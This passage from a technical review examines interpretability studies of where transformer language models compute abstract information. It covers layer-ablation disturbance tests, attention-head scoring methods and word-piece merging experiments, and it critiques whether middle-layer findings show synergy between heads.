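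The word probe is also limited, because it examines only what a layer adds and would miss a word's identity if an earlier layer had already written it to the residual stream. The result suggests that middle layers write less about individual words, but not that the model has lost this information.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated the intrinsic dimension of each layer's vectors, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which nearby vectors vary. For example, points along a curved wire in three-dimensional space have an intrinsic dimension of 1. Using up to 30 tokens from each of 50 GSM8K answers, they found lower values in the middle layers. This is consistent with a more compact representation, but compactness alone does not show that the layer represents rules.

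The other four models showed the same broad pattern, with a wider region in Qwen3-14B and more variation in Gemma3-12B. Of these measurements, the rule probe is the best evidence for an abstract middle stage because it controls for vocabulary and length.

### Four tests of what later layers need

Zhang and colleagues then removed the contribution of one layer and measured the effect on the layers after it. If $\Delta_l$ is what a later layer $l$ normally adds to the stream, and $\tilde\Delta_l$ is what it adds after the researchers interfere with an earlier layer $s$, the disturbance is

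$$D(s,l)=\frac{\lVert\Delta_l-\tilde\Delta_l\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_l\rVert}.$$

It is 0 if the later layer's contribution stays the same, 1 if it vanishes and 2 if it reverses direction. The researchers interfered in four ways:

1. They skipped the earlier layer throughout the prompt and the answer.
2. They skipped it only while the model processed the prompt, then measured the effect on the answer.
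3. They subtracted its contribution from the input of one later layer and recalculated only that layer.
4. They made the same subtraction but measured the effect only at later positions in the answer.

In all four tests, removing middle layers tended to cause the largest disturbances. The second test shows that the effect of middle layers can last beyond the prompt. The third and fourth show that later layers respond to the middle layers' output even when the layers in between stay unchanged.

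The first test resembles the pruning experiments but seems to give the opposite result. Both results can be correct because the tests measure different outcomes, and the disturbance measure cannot replace accuracy. Removing a middle layer might greatly change what later layers add but barely change the model's answer, either because later layers compensate or because the changes do not affect the task.

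It also does not adjust for the size of each layer's output. Lawson and Aitchison note that later parts of a standard transformer tend to produce larger outputs. Subtracting a middle layer's contribution may therefore disturb later layers more than subtracting an early layer's, simply because the subtracted vector is longer. Subtracting a random vector of the same length would control for this.

### Other ways to score attention heads

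*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) extends the analysis of GPT-2 and BERT discussed earlier to TinyLlama, which has 22 layers of 32 heads. It ranks individual heads using 500 GSM8K examples and finds the most important ones in layers 8 to 16.

The score approximates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's total payoff among its members. For each example, Bouchaffra records which token position the head gives the most weight to. The score for head $i$ is then

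$$\phi_i=H_i+\tfrac12\sum_{j\ne i}I(i;j),$$

where $H_i$ is the entropy of those positions and $I(i;j)$ is the mutual information with another head in the same layer. The formula does not use the model's answers, so "important" here does not mean that the model needs the head to solve the problem.

The formula also gives heads higher scores for sharing information. If three heads have an entropy of 2 bits each, each head scores 2 when they are independent and 4 when they are identical. This reverses the usual meaning of a Shapley value. If the payoff is joint entropy, independent heads contribute 2 bits each, while identical heads split a total of 2 bits. The general formula in Bouchaffra's paper implies that the mutual information should have a minus sign.

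With 31 other heads in each layer, the shared part can be up to 15.5 times as large as the head's own entropy. The peak in layers 8 to 16 could therefore mean that heads there share a lot of information. The peak's location agrees with that of the synergistic core, but the score is closer to a measure of redundancy than of synergy.

Bouchaffra found the score somewhat useful for choosing which heads to remove. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads in every layer of GPT-2 raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random removal. But the test removed a similar share of heads from each layer, so it does not show that middle layers matter more than others.

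Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, use a score that does depend on the answer. They hide a fact in a long text and ask a question that requires understanding the fact rather than copying it. For example, the model might have to read about the Eiffel Tower and answer "Yuki". The score measures how much more an attention head's output raises the correct answer's logit when the head attends to the relevant passage than when it attends to the rest of the text.

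In Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 4% of the total, reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling 50 random heads had little effect. Recall of well-known facts and simple two-number arithmetic stayed near normal with the highest-scoring heads disabled, so those heads were specific to finding information in the text.

In most of the models, these heads were in late layers. The table shows the range of layers covered by the ten highest-scoring groups of heads that share keys and values.

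| Model | Number of layers | Layers of the top ten groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 29–34 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 30–38 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 54–62 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 41–53 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 64 | 27–57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 0–47 |

In Qwen3-8B, disabling the same 50 attention heads reduced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The top groups lie in layers that Zhang and colleagues originally classed as late. These results are direct evidence against the idea that outer layers only pass information along.

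The score favours late heads because it measures their direct effect on the answer, whereas an early head may act through many later layers. Gema and colleagues therefore also copied individual head outputs from an intact prompt into one with the key fact missing or scrambled, then measured how much the correct answer recovered. The most effective heads in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B were again mostly in the upper layers, but the two methods' top-ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Gema and colleagues caution that the layer pattern depends on the method used to find the heads.

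### Combining word pieces

*Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) challenges the idea that any one region of the model combines meaning. The researchers merged the vectors of tokens that belong to the same word or phrase, then ran the remaining layers on the merged vectors. If a layer already represents "m", "amm" and "al" as the single unit "mammal", replacing the three vectors with their average should hardly hurt the model's performance.

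They tested eight models of up to 8 billion parameters on three tasks: finding a word from its definition, giving a synonym and naming a broader category. They used only questions that the intact model answered correctly. When they averaged word pieces in the definition task, accuracy fell by the following number of percentage points:

| Model | 1% depth | 25% depth | 75% depth | 100% depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
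| GPT-2 large | 9.2 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen-3B | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 23.5 | 16.2 | 31.0 | 10.6 |

Merging tokens generally did the most damage in the early and middle layers. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models spread composition across many layers, perhaps because training to predict the next token favors keeping detailed information about individual tokens.

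The results are also compatible with a more localised process. Merging tokens at a given depth tests whether the remaining layers still depend on having them separate. If a model combined word pieces entirely in its first quarter, merging them at the start would be harmful and merging them later would not. Llama3-8B comes close to this pattern, but Gemma-2B does not, since its largest loss comes from merging at 75% depth.

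The results also depend on how word pieces are merged. Llama3-8B still lost 60 points at 75% depth when the researchers kept only the last piece of each word instead of averaging the pieces. Combining word pieces is also much simpler than inferring a rule such as ABBA, so the two could happen in different layers.

### Why a shared location does not identify synergy

Most of these methods separate the first and last layers from those in between, but they draw the boundaries differently. In Llama-2-13B, Sun and colleagues found that the vectors in 34 or 35 of the 40 layers were similar enough to form one middle group. In Qwen3-8B, the middle region that Zhang and colleagues first described covers only 13 of 36 layers. A result that supports a broad middle stage may therefore not support a narrow synergistic core.

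Some agreement between methods is also expected because of the order of the layers. Early layers have done little processing of the text, and late layers must prepare the next token, so any measure of abstraction is likely to peak somewhere in between, whether or not the model combines information through synergy between heads.

In the rule experiment, whether the words match is synergistic information in the two words, like whether two coins differ. But a single head could compare the words and carry the result by itself, so the layer could contain an abstract rule without any synergy between its heads. An MLP block could also compute the rule from the heads' outputs, and the layer's probe would not show which component had computed it.

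Researchers could test the connection by training probes on the outputs of individual heads and pairs of heads from the same layer. The probes would need to be nonlinear, because a linear classifier cannot detect an exclusive-OR combination. If the probes decoded the rule much better from pairs with high persistent synergy than from either head alone, and other pairs in that layer showed no such gain, the synergy score would be measuring the kind of integration its proponents describe.
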